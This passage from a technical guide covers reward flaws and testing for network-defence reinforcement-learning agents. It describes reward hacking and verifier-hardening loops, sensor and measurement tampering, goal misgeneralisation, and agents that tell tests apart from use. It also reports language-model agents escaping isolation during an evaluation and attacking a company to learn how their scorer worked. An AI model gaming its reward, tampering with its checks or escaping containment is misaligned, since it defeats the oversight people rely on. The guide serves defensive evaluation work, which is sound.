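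A sparse reward has fewer terms to weigh against each other, but in MiniCAGE the two best sparse rewards led to more disruptions of the operational server than the standard reward did. Any harm the designer drops from the formula also stops affecting the return.

If the fault is in the simulator, the designer should correct the simulator, as the StarCraft researchers did when they changed what happened at the boundary of the fighting area. The fix should make the simulator more like the real network. Ending the episode whenever the agent uses the exploit would not be enough in CAGE 2. Every reward term there is a penalty, so ending an episode early prevents further losses, and a defender that was doing badly could raise its return by using the exploit on purpose. The designer should make one fix at a time and retest after each to measure how much it changes the scores.

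### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping, the safe kind of shaping mentioned earlier, can help when the reward already favours good behaviour but the agent is slow to learn it. The designer chooses a function Φ(s), called the potential, which is higher in states that seem more promising, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted total of the added terms is

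Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

where t runs from 0 to T − 1. The total is this short because every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once added and once subtracted, with the same discount. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The defender has no influence over the starting state, so the shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount. The ranking of the policies stays the same, and so do the best ones.

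For example, suppose Φ is −2 times the number of compromised machines, and γ is 1 for simplicity. Cleaning a machine then adds 2 points, and losing it again subtracts 2. A plain bonus of 2 for each cleaned machine would have no matching deduction, so a defender could collect it repeatedly by letting the intruder back in.

Designers can easily get two details wrong. If they don't set the potential to zero at the end of the episode, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains. In a 100-step episode with γ = 0.99, the defender would lose about 0.7 points for each machine still compromised at the end, which gives it a reason to clean machines just before the episode stops. The γ in the formula must also match the one used in training, or the terms don't cancel.

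The simulator computes the potential from the true state, so the cancellation doesn't depend on what the defender can see. But a bonus for changes the defender can't observe may be little more than noise to it.

Because the ranking doesn't change, potential-based shaping can't remove a reward flaw. A harmful policy that scores three points below the best one before shaping will still do so afterward. Designers can use this shaping to replace a riskier bonus, such as the +0.1 for making no intervention, but that alone may not be enough. Without the +0.1, disconnecting the machine in the one-machine example earns −1 and investigating earns −20, so disconnecting still scores higher.

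### Searching again after each repair

Each of these repairs, except correct potential-based shaping, can change which policy scores best. In the four-policy example, policy C had a return of 97 and disconnected 40% of staff machines from the network. Deducting 0.5 for each percentage point of machines disconnected lowers C's return to 77 and doesn't change the returns of A and B. Suppose a fifth policy, E, blocks the traffic of 35% of staff at the firewall and has a return of 96. The first search found C, which had a higher return than E. The repair doesn't affect E's return, so a new search would probably find E.

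The tester can first rescore the stored policies with the new reward, which takes minutes, to check that the harmful policies now rank lower and the acceptable ones still rank near the top. The tester can then continue training from a harmful policy to see whether it turns into a related one that gets around the repair. After that, the tester has to rerun the full search from the beginning. Even potential-based shaping requires a new search, because it can change which policies training reaches.

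### How a hacker-fixer loop works

The best measurements of repeated repair come from language-model agents, not protection agents. These agents do tasks on a computer and get their reward from a verifier. Two papers from June and October 2026 describe automatic loops for repairing verifiers, in which language models play three roles. A hacker tries to get the reward without doing the task, a fixer changes the verifier to block the method the hacker found, and a solver does the task honestly to check that the new verifier still accepts good work.

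In the June version, from Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, each round goes as follows:

1. The hacker gets up to three attempts, and sees a summary of its earlier failures before trying again. If all three fail, the loop stops.
2. The fixer studies the successful attack and edits the verifier.
3. The solver attempts the task once. If it passes, the loop keeps the edit. Otherwise the loop discards the edit, and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong.

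The hacker is allowed to read the verifier's code, though an agent doing the task normally can't. This gives a fairly weak model a better chance of finding flaws that a stronger one might find without the code.

The loop ran on KernelBench, a set of tasks in which the agent writes programs for graphics processors and earns more reward for faster ones. The tasks all use the same verifier, except for the calculation the program must perform, and Zhong and colleagues then attacked one repaired version of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the one in the loop, succeeded in 76% of attacks on the original verifier and in none on the repaired one.

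But the final verifier also rejected every honest solution. To save computation, the researchers had used a fixed reference solution as the solver. That solution never called a standard function for loading custom code, so it still passed when the fixer blocked the function. The fixer once corrected the problem, but the loop shares repairs between tasks, and later rounds copied the faulty defence back from other tasks. After the loop finished, the researchers gave the fixer an honest solution that had failed and prompted it to relax the verifier. The honest success rate with Gemini 3.1 Pro then rose to 98%, and the attacks still failed.

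On Terminal Bench, where agents work by typing commands, the solver was a language model that could try different approaches. Across 77 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's unaided attack success fell from 39% to 17%, and its honest success fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. One task required the agent to debug a statistical model. The fixer added a test that compared the agent's calculations with a reference, which blocked faked results but also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different formula.

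Some tasks could not be repaired. One required the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the verifier could check only that the file was gone. Similarly, a designer can't penalise an intruder for copying files if the simulator doesn't record copying.

### Counting the tasks that an agent can cheat

Both papers include an audit of five sets of terminal tasks. Three language models received the task descriptions and instructions to cheat, but not the verifiers' code. The June paper reports that the models could cheat on 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%). The October paper, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reports 409 of 1,860 (22%).

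The totals differ because some tasks belong to more than one set. According to Bercovich and colleagues, one pair of sets shares 88 tasks and another pair shares 20. The larger total counts these 108 tasks twice, and the smaller total counts them once.

The number of tasks that the models could cheat is harder to reconcile. Both audits count 238 of these tasks in SETA, the largest set, but the count for the other four sets rises from 85 to 171. Both also report the same 3,632 successful attacks, which suggests that the researchers changed which tasks they counted, not that they ran new attacks. *Terminal Wrench*, which covers the same 3,632 attacks, gives a third figure of 331 tasks, after a second, more thorough round of testing on 395 candidates.

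The audits therefore suggest that a model told to cheat can do so on roughly one in six to one in five tasks. This range doesn't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary use, and it isn't direct evidence about network simulators.

### Repeated repair compared with one-off repair

The October loop first moves the verifier to a separate environment and copies over only the files it needs from the agent, so the agent can't tamper with the scoring. It then runs for up to 15 rounds. Each repair must pass three checks: a review to make sure it hasn't weakened or hidden the tests, a replay of known honest solutions, and a new attempt by a solver that hasn't seen the verifier.

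The replay and the new attempt catch different mistakes. In one task, a proposed repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but failed a new honest one, because it no longer copied a file that solution needed. The fixer added the file back and kept the rest of its defence.

Zeng and colleagues ran the loop with GPT-5.6-Luna, one of OpenAI's weaker models, and tested its output with stronger models. The table shows the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, as percentages of individual attempts. "Unaided" means the attacker knew only the task and that its goal was to cheat.

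| Verifier | Honest success | Unaided attack | Attack with known exploits described | Attack with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Separated, before any repair | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8 | 18.3 | 10.5 | 76.8 |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8 | 13.1 | 7.2 | 72.9 |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |
| One-off repair with the three checks | 93.8 | 24.5 | 15.4 | 83.3 |
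| One-off repair without the checks | 83.0 | 18.6 | 8.8 | 72.5 |

Separating the verifier cut the unaided success rate from 69.9% to 30.1% before the loop had repaired anything, and the loop then cut it to 12.1%. A CAGE 2 defender can't edit the program that scores it, so separating the verifier would help little there. The second drop is a better guide to what repeated repair might achieve for a protection agent.

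The final column shows how many flaws remained. When Opus 5 could read the verifier's code, it still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts. An agent in training doesn't normally see that code, but it can make millions of attempts and gets a reward after each one. The success rate without the code therefore probably understates the risk of training on the repaired reward.

For the one-off repair, the researchers collected up to 15 successful attacks on the separated verifier and gave them to the fixer all at once. The fair comparison is with the version that used the three checks, and repeated repair did better on all three kinds of attack, though with slightly lower honest success. One task shows how this can happen. Both methods added tests that the agent couldn't edit, but those tests relied on other software that it could edit. The loop's next attack exposed this weakness and the fixer removed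 it, whereas the one-off repair left it in place. When Opus 5 could read the code, it beat the one-off version in all three attempts and the loop's version in none.

However, calls to language models cost about six times as much in the full loop, roughly $153 compared with $25. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't attribute the whole difference to repetition. The 102 tasks also included only those that Luna could both solve and cheat on, so the figures don't describe tasks in general. On 155 SETA tasks, Opus 5 still succeeded in 35.1% of unaided attacks after the repairs.

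Without the three checks, the loop reduced the success rate for attacks with the verifier's code further, to 57.5%, but it also reduced honest success to 71.2%. A verifier that rejects everything would stop every attack, so a tester should always report honest success alongside attack success.

Reading the code also made a large difference to the hacker in the loop. When that hacker couldn't read it, Opus 5's final success rates were 25.8% unaided and 91.2% with the code, both much worse than for the full loop. For a network defender, this is a reason to give some searches both the reward code and the simulator's hidden state.

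A similar cycle could work for a protection agent. The searches for harmful policies would replace the hacker, and the designer would act as the fixer. The tester would replace the solver by checking that the owners' standard procedure and several acceptable trained policies still score near the top. The tester should also train a new agent on the repaired reward and look for acceptable ways to defend the network that the stored policies don't include.

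A capable language model used as a searcher needs strict isolation from real systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a cyber evaluation in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how their scorer worked.

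### When a search stops finding flaws

The October loop stops after 15 rounds, or earlier if three attacks in a row fail and certain other conditions hold. When it stops early, it labels the task "robust", which Zeng and colleagues describe as an observed result, not a guarantee. The loop gave one KernelBench task this label after accepting five repairs, but Opus 5 later found another exploit, in which the program did its work on a processor that the timer didn't measure.

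The table shows how a weak searcher can make a reward look finished. Between rounds 5 and 15, unaided success fell by only one percentage point, so a tester who watched that figure alone might have stopped at round 5. Over the same rounds, success with the verifier's code fell by almost ten points, because the loop was still removing flaws. The tester should use the strongest search available to decide when to stop.

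### Planting flaws to test the search

The tester can estimate how much a search misses by planting flaws in the reward and counting how many the search finds. In CAGE 2, for example, someone could remove the penalty for root access on one user machine, or make Restore free on the enterprise servers. The people running the search shouldn't know what the planted flaws are. Each flaw should go into a separate copy of the simulator, because an agent that finds one may spend the rest of its training exploiting it.

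Suppose the search finds 15 of 20 planted flaws, or 75%, and also finds nine real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 9 / 0.75 = 12 real flaws, and the search has missed about three. With only 20 planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the search's success rate runs from about 51% to 91%, which implies between 10 and 18 real flaws. The true number may well be higher, since people tend to plant flaws they can easily imagine.

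Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted flaws in 21 text-based games for testing language models and added software that automatically records when an agent exploits one. Twelve models exploited a bug in the game's code in 34.8% of runs on average, but rewrote an opponent's instructions in only 3.8%. One model, GPT-5.4, never read a hidden file containing the answer but exploited a bug in 28% of runs. A search's success with one kind of flaw is therefore a poor guide to its success with another, so the tester should plant several kinds.

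The same study shows why a search needs time. Three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover the flaw, so a search that lasted a single game would often have missed it. Once a model had exploited the flaw, it almost always did so again.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) did something similar with 89 terminal tasks, leaving the solution and the tests in a folder that the agent could open. They call their method "sound but not complete" because every recorded exploit is real, but the software can't detect exploits of flaws that nobody planted. Of the four models they compared on this benchmark and on ImpossibleBench, GLM-5.2 exploited flaws most often on the first and least often on the second, which is further evidence that the kind of flaw matters.

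Both studies measure how often agents exploit flaws while doing an ordinary task. That rate depends on an agent's willingness to cheat as well as its ability to find a flaw, so it doesn't directly measure how well a dedicated search would do. A tester would use the same kind of environment but reward the searcher for finding flaws.

### Comparing two searches

The tester can also estimate the number of missed flaws without planting any, by running two searches and seeing how much their results overlap. Suppose the first finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and eight appear in both. The second search found eight of the 12 flaws that the first had found, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the flaws, its 10 imply a total of 15:

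N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m = (12 × 10) / 8 = 15.

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws the two searches found, and m is the number that both found. Together they found 14 different flaws, so by this estimate one remains.

This works only if the searches are independent, meaning that the second search is no more likely to find a flaw the first one found than any other flaw. In practice, some flaws are easy for almost any search to find. Suppose there are eight easy flaws, which both searches always find, and 40 hard ones, of which the first search finds 10% and the second 5%. On average, the first search finds 8 + 4 = 12 flaws, the second finds 8 + 2 = 10, and about eight are found by both. These are the same results as before, but the true total is 48 instead of 15.

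Comparing very different methods, such as a diversity search and a trained attacker, makes sense because two runs of one method will tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the estimate too low. But if each method is good at finding flaws that the other misses, the overlap is small and the estimate is too high.

The tester also needs a rule for deciding when two findings are the same flaw. If several harmful policies exploit one missing penalty, they should count once, because one repair would remove them all. The estimate covers only the current reward, and a repair can create new flaws that neither search could have found.

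### What a thousand clean episodes show

A tester might run the finished defender for 1,000 episodes and see no serious failure. If episodes fail independently, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, as for training runs that all miss a harmful policy, with p now the failure rate and n the number of episodes. The highest failure rate consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes the chance 5%:

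p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 1,000 episodes this gives about 0.3%, or one failure in 333 episodes. The approximation, known as the rule of three, is convenient for choosing the size of a test. The tester would need about 30,000 episodes without a failure to bring the limit down to 0.01%.

The calculation assumes that the defender will face the same mix of situations in use as it did in the test, but a real attacker can choose the situation. Suppose the defender fails whenever an intruder waits for 40 steps before leaving its first machine. If none of the test attackers waits that long, the defender could pass a million episodes without a failure. An attacker that discovered the weakness could use it every time, and the failure rate would be 100%.

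For an adaptive attacker, the number of training runs is more informative than the number of episodes. Suppose the tester trains 20 attackers from scratch against the frozen defender, and none causes a serious failure. The same formula gives an upper limit of about 14% on the chance that another training run of the same kind would succeed. Lowering that limit to 0.3% would take about 1,000 runs without a serious failure, and even then the limit wouldn't apply to an attacker trained differently.

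The test also has to use new episodes. If the tester finds a failure, repairs it and replays the same 1,000 episodes without finding another failure, the 0.3% limit doesn't apply, because those episodes guided the repair. The result applies only to the trained defender that was tested. Another agent trained on the same reward with a different seed might learn a different policy, so its owners would need to test it separately.

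## Flaws that the search cannot show

Estimates of failure rates and missed flaws cover only flaws that a search could detect. Some flaws leave every score unchanged, and others involve events that never happen in the simulator. Running more episodes won't reveal either kind.

### Harms that neither score counts

The searches identify harmful policies by comparing each policy's proxy return with the independent measure. But the same people usually write the proxy and the measure, and they can leave the same thing out of both.

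Using Restore on a real computer could destroy the evidence investigators need to work out how an intruder got in. The CAGE 2 reward has no term for lost evidence, and the counts suggested earlier for the independent measure cover only compromised machines, disrupted services and staff time.

Suppose two defenders each restore five user machines per episode, but only one copies each disk first. If copying is instant, both get the same return and the same independent scores, although the owners of the machines restored without copies can't tell which stolen password the intruder used. If copying takes an extra step, the intruder keeps root access for that step, and the defender that copies loses another 0.1 points per restore. Training then favours restoring without a copy, which destroys the evidence. A search for harm can't find this fault, because it looks for high values of a harm measure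 that stays the same when evidence is destroyed.

The risk of missing a flaw is greatest when the reward and the measure count the same thing. In Yawning Titan, the sparse positive reward and the ground-truth score that Bates and colleagues used both depend only on compromised machines, so good results on both provide almost no evidence about other kinds of harm.

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) explain in *Expectation Alignment* how such omissions arise. Designers choose a reward by imagining what an agent would do with it, so the choice depends on what they believe about the agent and its surroundings. They may leave out an outcome, such as a robot jumping onto a table, because they think it can't happen. A network designer who believes that every machine already sends its logs to a central server has no reason to think about lost evidence.

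Mechergui and Sreedharan write an expectation as a limit on how often a policy visits certain states. For lost evidence, it would be

Σ x(s) = 0,

where x(s) is how often the policy visits state s, and the sum runs over every state with a wiped disk and no copy. Designers accept a reward if every policy they think it could produce meets all their expectations in the world as they picture it. The reward is misspecified if an optimal policy breaks one of those expectations in the agent's actual environment.

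Sometimes no reward can both look right to the designer and produce the right behavior. Suppose an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the designer has mixed them up. Any reward that looks right to the designer will then make the agent press the unsafe switch. Asking the designer to check the formula won't solve this. But the designer is still right that the agent should reach the safe state, so it makes more sense to ask them about outcomes.

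Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore propose an algorithm that uses the written reward to infer what the designer might expect, then queries the designer. They evaluated it on standard benchmark problems, not on network defence. Their framework also allows the designer's model of the environment to be less detailed than the real environment, so that several real states count as one. If the designer thinks only of "a clean machine", queries in those terms can't take account of whether somebody copied its disk.

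A tester could start from the simulator instead, by listing every variable that neither score uses. For each variable K, the tester searches for two policies that solve

maximise |K(π) − K(π′)|, with J₁(π) ≈ J₁(π′) and H(π) ≈ H(π′).

The tester then shows the owners both policies and asks which they prefer. If they have a strong preference, the independent measure needs an additional count. Investigators, lawyers and ordinary staff should also take part, because each group knows of harms the designers may never have encountered. The method still works only if the simulator has a variable for the harm.

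### Sensors that show a safe asset

The simulator's true state is not available on a real network, where the owners have only alerts and logs. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the danger with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, in which an AI system guards a diamond. The system works as follows:

1. A predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
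2. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and a model learns to imitate their judgements.
3. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good.

Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people rate them by the video. One sequence might stop a thief. Another might let the thief take the diamond but leave a fake in its place, or tamper with the camera to keep showing a diamond. The videos look equally good, so the ratings don't favor stopping the thief.

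A CAGE 2 defender can't raise its reward by tampering with sensors, because none of its 145 actions changes a sensor and its reward is computed from the true state. A search that finds no flaws in CAGE 2 therefore doesn't show whether a real defender would tamper with sensors if it had permission to stop programs or change settings. If the owners continued to train such a defender to keep the number of alerts low, it could score well by switching off the program that raises them. To test for this in advance, the tester has to add sensor-changing actions to the simulator and compute the reward from the sensors, while keeping the true state for the independent measure.

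#### More sensors and random tests

Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors, such as additional cameras, are worth having, but they don't want to rely on them. A system that plans well enough might fool all the sensors, and they consider it dangerous to keep adding more to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

Evidence from physical sensors supports their caution. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) tests methods for detecting false data from a city's pedestrian traffic sensors. When an attacker made the false readings consistent across all the sensors it controlled, every detector that looked only for statistical irregularities did much worse. Detectors that had learned the usual correlations between sensors also did worse, because an attacker can preserve those correlations. Checks based on physical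 laws are harder to evade. A rough equivalent is possible in a network because data leaving one machine has to pass through other equipment, where traffic counts can contradict a doctored log.

Random tests of the sensors may also help. In *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, Li and Vavrek (2026) took measurements with radiation detectors at randomly chosen settings and compared them with another detector's. This exposed a representative tampering attempt, though small differences between the detectors made the comparison harder. The owners of a network could stage harmless intrusions at random times and check that the right alerts appear. This would catch a sensor that somebody had switched off, but probably not one altered to ignore a single intruder.

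#### Asking the predictor

In the SmartVault, the predictor can forecast a doctored video only if its calculations somehow account for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a second component, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer.

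Two very different reporters would pass this training. One translates the predictor's calculations into an honest answer, while the other works out what a person watching the video would believe. They give the same answers in every simple case and differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people. If people make mistakes in the training answers, training favours the second reporter, because that reporter copies the mistakes.

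*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies the problem experimentally in language models. In one of its four datasets, each example is a short Python program in which a protector and a robber act on a vault. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In a fake positive, the diamond is gone but all three checks pass, for instance because the robber left an equally hard rock and other code made the remaining two checks pass.

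Each version of this dataset has 5,000 trusted training examples, whose measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives. A detector has access to the measurements but never to the true answers for the untrusted examples. Its score is the probability that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers also trained other detectors on the true answers, which gives a rough ceiling on the score.

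| Dataset | What the measurements check | Training examples | Detectors trained without the true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three properties of the vault | 25,000 in each of eight versions | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an auditor would find that an AI had reached a profit target | 3,825 | Three methods beat the simple baselines |
| Text properties | Whether an edited text has three features | 5,313 | The best method beat the simple baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
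| Function correctness | Whether a program passes its tests | 113,560 | No method beat the best simple baseline |

Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the first two datasets. In their results section they write that no method came close to the ceiling, but in their discussion they write that some almost matched it. The last dataset is the closest to a problem that programmers already face. Even predicting the measurements was hard there, with a score of 0.77 for individual measurements compared with 0.97 for the diamonds. The researchers attribute much of the poor result to this difficulty.

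One of the more successful methods looks for failed attempts at tampering. Someone trying to falsify three measurements will sometimes falsify only two, and a detector can learn from the resulting disagreement. This is a reason to keep several different records of the same network event and to investigate whenever they disagree.

Some detectors trained only on trusted examples scored well below 0.5 on the generated stories, which means they tended to rate fakes as more genuine than real successes. The examples in all four datasets were also fixed in advance, so no agent was learning to evade the detectors. A protection agent whose reward depended on such a detector would be under pressure to learn to evade it.

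Another approach is to look for unusual activity inside the model. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the aim as distinguishing predictions in which the diamond really stays in the vault from those in which somebody tampers with the cameras. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many such detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks, and the researchers think the techniques need to improve before they are used in high-stakes settings.

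These methods also need a model that predicts sensor readings. A CAGE 2 defender trained with PPO learns to choose actions and estimate future reward, so its owners would have to train a separate predictor first.

### What the simulator leaves out

If the simulator does not model a harm, even a perfect search will not reveal it. By contrast, an agent that exploits a simulator flaw at least produces a suspicious episode that somebody can replay.

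Hicks and colleagues distinguish two gaps between a simulator and a real network. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated and the real machines, users and attackers. The modelling gap comes from turning the problem into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. An exact copy of the network would close only the virtualisation gap. As an example of the modelling gap, a single workstation may hold a terabyte of data, but a CAGE 2 defender sees four bits per machine.

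Real users change their behaviour in response to the defender. If it keeps resetting their computers, staff might move their work to personal laptops that nobody monitors. Simulated users who just wait for their machines to come back would never do this, so lost time would be the only visible harm.

Timing is a less obvious problem. Events on a real network overlap and arrive out of order, whereas a simulator divides them into steps. The discount factor and the episode length usually assume that each step lasts equally long. Suppose a step represents one minute. An episode of 100 steps then covers an hour and 40 minutes, so an intruder who waits until the next day never appears. Making the episodes longer isn't enough. With γ = 0.99, a loss 1,440 steps later has a weight of

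0.99¹⁴⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0000005.

A stoppage worth 10 points tomorrow would count for about 0.000005 points today. To give it half its full weight, the designer would need a γ of about 0.9995, which would probably make training slower and less stable.

Volt Typhoon, the campaign that the CyGym study modelled, has lasted for years. Slow attacks are also hard to detect with real sensors. In the pedestrian study, one attack gradually increased the false readings over 30 days, and every method detected it late because each hour's change was smaller than the normal variation.

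The workshop's specialists based their account of the two gaps on experience, not on an experiment that measured how much worse protection agents perform outside the simulator. Hicks and colleagues recommend checking that the simulator's observations, actions, state changes and rewards match those from real software on real or virtual machines. The tester could also try to reproduce each of the organisation's last 20 security incidents in the simulator. If eight of them involve something it can't represent, such as a phone call that tricks an employee, the tester should list those eight in the report as untested.

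### The right reward but the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that remain capable in a new environment but pursue a goal other than the one their reward describes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which the stated goal is an imperfect proxy. Goal misgeneralisation is a kind of policy weakness, because the reward would correctly score the result as bad. It may be more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, since the agent pursues the wrong goal skilfully.

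In a well-known experiment, an agent played CoinRun, a video game where it avoids enemies and obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Running right and fetching the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so searching those levels could not have revealed which goal the agent had learned.

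The same thing happened in other games. An agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, rewarded for opening chests, was trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it tended to collect all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

A count of successes can hide the fact that an agent has learned the wrong goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, and the small difference could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A tester should therefore compare a defender's results in new situations with those of a script that pursues the suspected wrong goal.

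#### A possible case in network defence

The CAGE 2 attacker looks for services on a machine before exploiting it, so signs of scanning usually come before an intrusion. A defender that learned to clean recently scanned machines might score almost as well as one that learned to remove intruders. Against an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and scans nothing, it would keep resetting the wrong machines. (The trained CAGE 2 defenders mentioned earlier relied much more on signs of access than on signs of scanning, so this mistake is unlikely in them.)

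Suppose one training episode in 1,000 includes an intruder of this kind, and a policy that pursues the wrong goal loses 40 points in that episode. The average loss is 40/1,000 = 0.04 points per episode, far too small to notice among the normal differences between training runs. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that if situations that distinguish the wrong goal from the intended one are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still be very close to optimal.

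#### How much variety is enough

In the CoinRun experiment, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to pursue it anywhere in the level. In two of the three maze tasks that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third task, about 1% was enough.

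They also tested a way to make better use of rare levels. The regret of policy π in level θ is how far its return V falls short of the best possible:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

An adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. In the network example, the best defender might lose 5 points to the intruder with the stolen password, while the trained one loses 45. The regret is the difference, 40, so the adversary would choose that episode often. An episode where every defender loses 100 points has zero regret, but an attacker that maximises the defender's losses would concentrate on it and could miss the agent's wrong goal. Testers therefore have a reason to train some attackers on regret. PAIRED, the environment-building method described earlier, estimates regret by comparing two agents.

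In the task where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in one corner, every regret-based method learned to seek the cheese rather than the corner when only 1% of levels distinguished the two goals. The strongest method, given the exact best possible return, worked at every percentage the researchers tried, down to 0.001%. But no one can calculate that return exactly on a realistic network. When the same method had to estimate it in the keys-and-chests task, it did worse than ordinary training.

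If no training level distinguishes the two goals, the adversary can help only if it can create one that does. The method also assumes that the reward is reliable in those unusual situations, where designers have had the least practice. It therefore can't replace the checks on the reward.

#### What agents keep from earlier training

The training history matters too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular shape and colour. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. The researchers put each agent in mazes with 276 different pairs of objects, many of them new, and recorded which object it reached first.

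The choices were surprisingly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score s and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the others, so the agents hadn't simply become erratic in new situations. They also continued to favour features of the first object after training on the second, even when the second lacked those features.

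After designers repair a faulty reward, it is safer to train a new agent from scratch for deployment than to continue training the old one. Even after further training on the repaired reward, the old agent may behave correctly in every test and still pursue its original goal in an unfamiliar setting. The mazes were very simple, so the result supports caution but is a poor estimate of the risk.

It is hard to guess which features an agent will rely on. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young also developed a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. If the method works outside mazes, testers could use it to choose which unfamiliar situations to try first.

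An agent can also change its own circumstances by improving. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents harvested trees in a simulated world. While the agents were still clumsy, faster chopping always brought more reward. After they became skilled, they continued in the same way, cut down the whole forest and earned nothing for a long time, though they eventually learned to harvest sustainably. Similarly, a defender that is still too slow to overdo restores might learn that more of them are always better.

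### Exploits beyond the searcher's skill

A search may also miss an exploit that is too difficult for the searcher but that a larger agent could use, as happened with some of the traffic proxies. Small differences in skill can matter a great deal when an exploit has many steps. Suppose an exploit takes 20 correct actions in a row. A searcher that gets each one right half the time completes the sequence about once in a million attempts, so it would probably find nothing in 100,000 episodes. An agent that gets each action right 90% of the time succeeds in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its attempts.

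Christiano and colleagues describe a similar problem with their reporter. When a weak AI system tampers, people can easily see it, so they can label the tampering correctly and train the reporter on those labels. A stronger system may tamper in ways that nobody could label, so a reporter that answers well about the weak system may not answer well about the strong one.

Giving the searcher the reward code and the simulator's hidden state partly makes up for its lack of skill. The owners can also limit the deployed agent by switching off further learning and removing actions it doesn't need. Neither limit applies to attackers, who will have better tools every year. A clean result should therefore have an expiry date, and the tester should repeat the search when much stronger models become available.

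An agent that can distinguish a test from real use may behave differently in the two. The benchmark *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures how well leading language models can make this distinction.

### How far other checks can narrow the gaps

Many of these problems have partial solutions. Testers can check sensors against the simulator's hidden state, plant flaws to see whether a search is too weak to find them, and deploy the agent in stages so that it interacts with real users before it controls anything important. All three are worth doing, but each has limits.

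The hidden state is most useful for detecting sensor tampering, as long as the simulator lets agents and attackers change the sensors. But it contains only what somebody programmed, so it can't show a harm that no variable records. Even a recorded harm goes unnoticed if nobody checks the variable.

The tester can also plant flaws other than errors in the reward. To test for shared omissions, the tester could remove staff time from both the reward and the independent measure, and see whether the engineers who review the episodes notice the disruption. To test for misgeneralisation, the tester could train a defender in a simulator where every intruder scans first, and check whether the search for attackers finds one that doesn't. On the real network, the owners could hire a team to break in and record everything it does, which would give them a reliable record of at least one intruder to compare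 with the alerts. These exercises can show that a check is weak, but a check that passes is less informative, because people can only plant flaws they have already thought of.

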